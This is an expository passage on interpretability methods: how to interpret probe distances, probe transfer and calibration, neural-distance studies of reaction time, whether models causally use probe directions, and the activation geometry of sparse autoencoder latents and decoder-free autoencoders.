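If both groups have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix and are equally common, the whitened score is exactly the logarithm of the odds that an activation belongs to the first group. In the example, the score is 0.5x + 8y − 18. At (12, 1) it is −4, so the activation has a 1.8% probability of belonging to the first group. The difference-of-means probe places the same activation a large positive distance from its boundary, so distance can be a sound measure of confidence for one probe and misleading for another fitted to the same data.

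Some probes estimate the chance that a model will answer a question correctly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes either to whether an answer is correct or to the fraction of 50 sampled answers that are correct, which measures how reliably the model answers the question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on trivia and school mathematics and found that probes generally did better than asking a model to state its confidence, with the largest advantage on trivia. The exception was one model whose stated confidence did slightly better than its probe on mathematics.

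#### Degree

We can test whether distance from a probe's boundary measures degree by training the probe on yes/no labels and comparing its scores with graded ratings not used in training. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) trained probes on responses labelled good or bad, then compared their scores with detailed quality ratings from people and GPT models. For a probe on the language model Phi-4, the correlations across seven sets of ratings averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. The distance carried some information about degree, but a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the ratings. Disagreement among the raters may explain some of the remaining variation.

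#### Transfer to new data

A probe's distances may also mean something different on another kind of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained truth probes in several domains and measured how well each worked in the others. The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors explained 56% of the variation in transfer performance. A version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data explained 98%:

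w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The numerator of this fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the fraction is the correlation between the scores. A transferred probe that gives nearly the same scores as the domain's own probe should separate the examples about as well, so the close fit is not very surprising.

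The result does show that ordinary cosines can mislead. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly in fewer than 100, so two weight vectors could differ greatly in the remaining dimensions with little effect on the scores. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a related problem. Its raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the same data because a few very large coordinates dominated them.

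### Distance and human reaction time

Neuroscientists have tested whether distances from a fitted boundary predict how quickly people categorise images. They treat each recorded brain response to an image as a point in an activation space and fit the boundary by training a linear classifier on these points.

Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics*, base this approach on signal detection theory, which models perception as a noisy measurement that an observer compares with a threshold. A measurement close to the threshold is ambiguous, so the decision should take longer. Distance from the threshold should therefore correlate negatively with reaction time.

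In two experiments, people judged whether objects were animate. The first used fMRI recordings of the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, for 92 images. People responded faster to images that were farther from the classifier's boundary between animate and inanimate objects, even though the recordings and the reaction times came from different people. The second experiment, reported in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson, 2015), used MEG to follow brain activity in steps of 20 milliseconds. Distance from the boundary correlated with reaction time when the classifier could best distinguish the two categories.

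In both experiments, most of the correlation came from the animate objects. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, which predicts the same relationship on both sides of the boundary. Shape could also have contributed to the correlation, since animals tend to look alike. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, chose objects whose shape and animacy varied independently and still found that neural distance correlated with reaction time.

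Later studies used photographs of scenes. In *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization*, distances from a boundary between natural and man-made scenes, measured about 100 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, predicted reaction times. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* (Singer, Karapetian and colleagues, 2025) used fMRI to find the brain areas where such distances predict reaction times. Judging natural against man-made scenes and judging specific categories, such as beaches, involved largely different areas. When people instead reported the colour of a cross at the centre of the image, the correlations reversed, which suggests that the irrelevant scene information interfered with the task.

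These results support interpreting distance from the boundary as ease or confidence more than as degree of category membership. People might recognise a dog faster than a sea sponge without thinking that the dog is more of an animal. Singer and colleagues also stress that the correlation doesn't show that the measured activity causes the behaviour.

### Whether the model uses the direction

In an artificial network, we can test whether a probe's direction has a causal role by moving activations along it. If the model relies on that direction, the output should change in a way that fits the concept. The reason *Line of Sight* (2025) gives for combining probes with steering is that probes often find features that have no causal role.

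Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this can happen in probes that predict a quantity by least squares. They split the weight vector into parts along the principal components of the activations. The weight along each component is

c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on squared weights. Fitting with this penalty is called ridge regression.

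Without the penalty, dividing by s² inflates the weights on components that hardly vary. With 8,000 examples and a target whose variance is 1, a component unrelated to the target typically gets a weight of about 0.011 by chance if its standard deviation is 1, but about 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. The probe's direction can therefore consist mostly of components that the network ignores.

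Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that tracks the hidden state of a random process, and on Llama-2-7B, where the probes predicted people's birth years. For Llama, they replaced an activation's component along the probe's direction with the value from a prompt about another person, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match that person's. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from the effects of such interventions.

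| Model | Method | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

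The probes without a penalty decoded best, but moving activations along them had almost no effect. For Llama, the error after intervention was 13.7, the same as without it. Testing on new examples revealed the problem with the Llama probe, whose decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not with the small transformer's probe, which still decoded better than ridge regression. So accurate decoding of new examples doesn't guarantee that the network uses the probe's direction. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty based on its effect under intervention, so their results don't show that a penalty chosen for accuracy would work as well.

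Sadeghi and Becker asked which direction best detects a concept and which best changes it. They built a family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and Δμ is the difference of means. A small λ gives nearly the whitened direction when Σ is invertible, and a large λ gives nearly the difference of means. In the eight-point example, λ = 2 gives (1, 4), the same direction as logistic regression. With yes/no labels, ridge regression produces the same family, so the two papers study closely related choices.

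The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three language models from different families. For a fair comparison between directions, each push was scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Detection was best when λ was close to the average within-group variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered better, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for probing and steering.

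The eight-point example shows why the best direction for detecting the groups need not be the best direction to push along. The whitened direction, (1, 16), gives little weight to the first coordinate because that coordinate is noisy. Pushing along (1, 16) therefore changes the second coordinate sixteen times as much as the first, although the groups differ equally in both. Multiplying (1, 16) by the covariance matrix of all eight activations gives (76, 76), which points along the difference of means.

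Even successful steering is limited evidence about mechanism. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering along a difference of means worked far better than steering along random directions of the same length or directions computed from shuffled labels. The effect therefore depends on the direction, but, as the paper notes, the model may also represent the behaviour in other ways.

### The regions of sparse autoencoder latents

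A sparse autoencoder learns many hyperplanes at once. Given an activation vector x, its encoder computes a pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for each unit, called a latent, and an activation function sets most of these values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs x by adding up the active latents' learned directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents.

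Researchers usually interpret a latent from the inputs that activate it, so the shape of its active region limits which concepts it can represent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares these regions for three common activation functions.

With ReLU, the region where the latent is active is a half-space whose edge is the hyperplane where z is zero. JumpReLU outputs z if it exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise, which shifts the edge of this half-space θ/‖w‖ units beyond that hyperplane. For example, if z = x − 1 and θ = 2, the latent switches on at x = 3, and its activation jumps from 0 to 2. The threshold removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones.

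TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations, so whether a latent is active depends on the others. Suppose three latents in a plane have weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, with no biases. With ReLU, the middle latent is active from −45° to 135°. With TopK and k = 1, it is active only from 22.5° to 67.5°, where its pre-activation is the largest. For larger k, the region where a latent is active can consist of several such wedges.

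Each shape fails to capture some concepts. A half-space can't isolate a concept that is surrounded by others. A wedge can isolate such a concept if it has its own range of angles, but a wedge without biases can't distinguish a short activation vector from a long one in the same direction. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts vary in more dimensions than others.

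Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of a concept's examples that activate the latent with the share of the latent's activations that belong to the concept, and has a maximum of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that no line could separate. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

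Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose latents compete according to their squared distances from learned points instead of hyperplanes. Its regions can enclose a cluster, and its best latents scored 1 for both kinds of cluster in the first test. However, SpaDE can split one concept among several overly specialised latents, and they don't claim that it is best for all data.

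When a sparse autoencoder's latents can't be negative, it takes two of them to represent a concept with two opposite ends. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the pre-activations with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, so one latent can represent both ends by being active far from its hyperplane on either side.

#### Combining latents

Several half-spaces together can isolate a concept that no single half-space can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for finite sets of examples. One ReLU latent can isolate a concept if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't meet the convex hull of the other examples. Several latents that must all be active can isolate it if the convex hull of its examples contains none of the other examples.

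XOR meets only the second condition, because the two classes' diagonals cross but the class 1 diagonal contains neither class 0 corner. So two latents are enough to identify class 1, one active where x + y is above 0.5 and the other where it is below 1.5. A concept that forms a ring around another fails both conditions, because its hull contains the concept inside the ring.

These conditions show what suitable latents could represent, but training may not find such latents. In a test with a surrounded cluster, Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 score from 0.41 with one trained ReLU latent to 0.89 with seven. For photographs of tench, a type of fish, five latents raised it from 0.45 to 0.77. Of 15 concepts from images and reviews, 13 had their best ReLU score with more than one latent. But when Zhang and colleagues included TopK autoencoders, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12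 of the 15, because competition among latents already gives each one several boundaries.

Researchers examined 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, looking for latents that represent a token's first letter. Of the latents that came closest to representing a letter, only 5% roughly matched it. The latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and the latents seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start". A latent can therefore have a consistent meaning that differs from the label a researcher gives it.

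### An autoencoder without a decoder

Oursland's distance interpretation leads to another design. In January 2026, *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* described a single layer of ReLU neurons that learns without reconstructing its input. Each output dⱼ counts as a distance from component j, so zero means the best possible match. The main part of the training objective is

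−log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

which is low when at least one component is close to the input. The gradient of this expression with respect to dⱼ is the softmax share exp(−dⱼ)/Σₖ exp(−dₖ), called the component's responsibility. For distances of 0, 1 and 2, the responsibilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so training pulls the closest component towards the input most strongly.

This term has a trivial solution in which every distance is zero for every input. The paper prevents this by rewarding variance in each component's output, and it penalizes correlations to stop components from duplicating each other. The table shows results on MNIST with 64 components when some of these terms were left out. Redundancy measures the correlations between components, and entropy measures how evenly the responsibilities are spread.

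| Terms in the objective | Dead components | Redundancy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 64 | – | 4.16 |
| Distance and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 |
| Distance, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

The first three rows fit the theory's predictions. The last row is harder to interpret, because removing the distance term barely changed the redundancy and left no dead components. The comparison doesn't include classification accuracy, so we can't tell how much the distance term contributes to useful features.

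A linear classifier trained on the full decoder-free model's outputs reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard sparse autoencoder that also had 64 latents. The decoder-free model used half as many parameters, and its weights looked like whole digits. On average, 17 of its 64 outputs were above zero for each image, compared with 32 for the standard autoencoder.

The paper describes this sparsity as specialisation, with each input activating only a few components. Under the distance interpretation, however, a positive output means that the input does not match perfectly. The other 47 components have a distance of zero, so they count as perfect matches. The entropy is consistent with this, since 3.85 is the value for 47 components sharing responsibility equally. The few active outputs therefore seem to record which components an image fails to match, rather than which prototype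 it is close to.

The accuracy comparison is also limited. Sparse autoencoders usually have more latents than inputs, but this one had 64 latents for 784 pixels, and neither model was tuned much. A classifier trained directly on the pixels reaches about 92%, so the standard autoencoder was a weak baseline. The standard autoencoder did reconstruct the images much better, with an error of 0.026 against 0.143, though the decoder-free model had to use its encoder weights in reverse.
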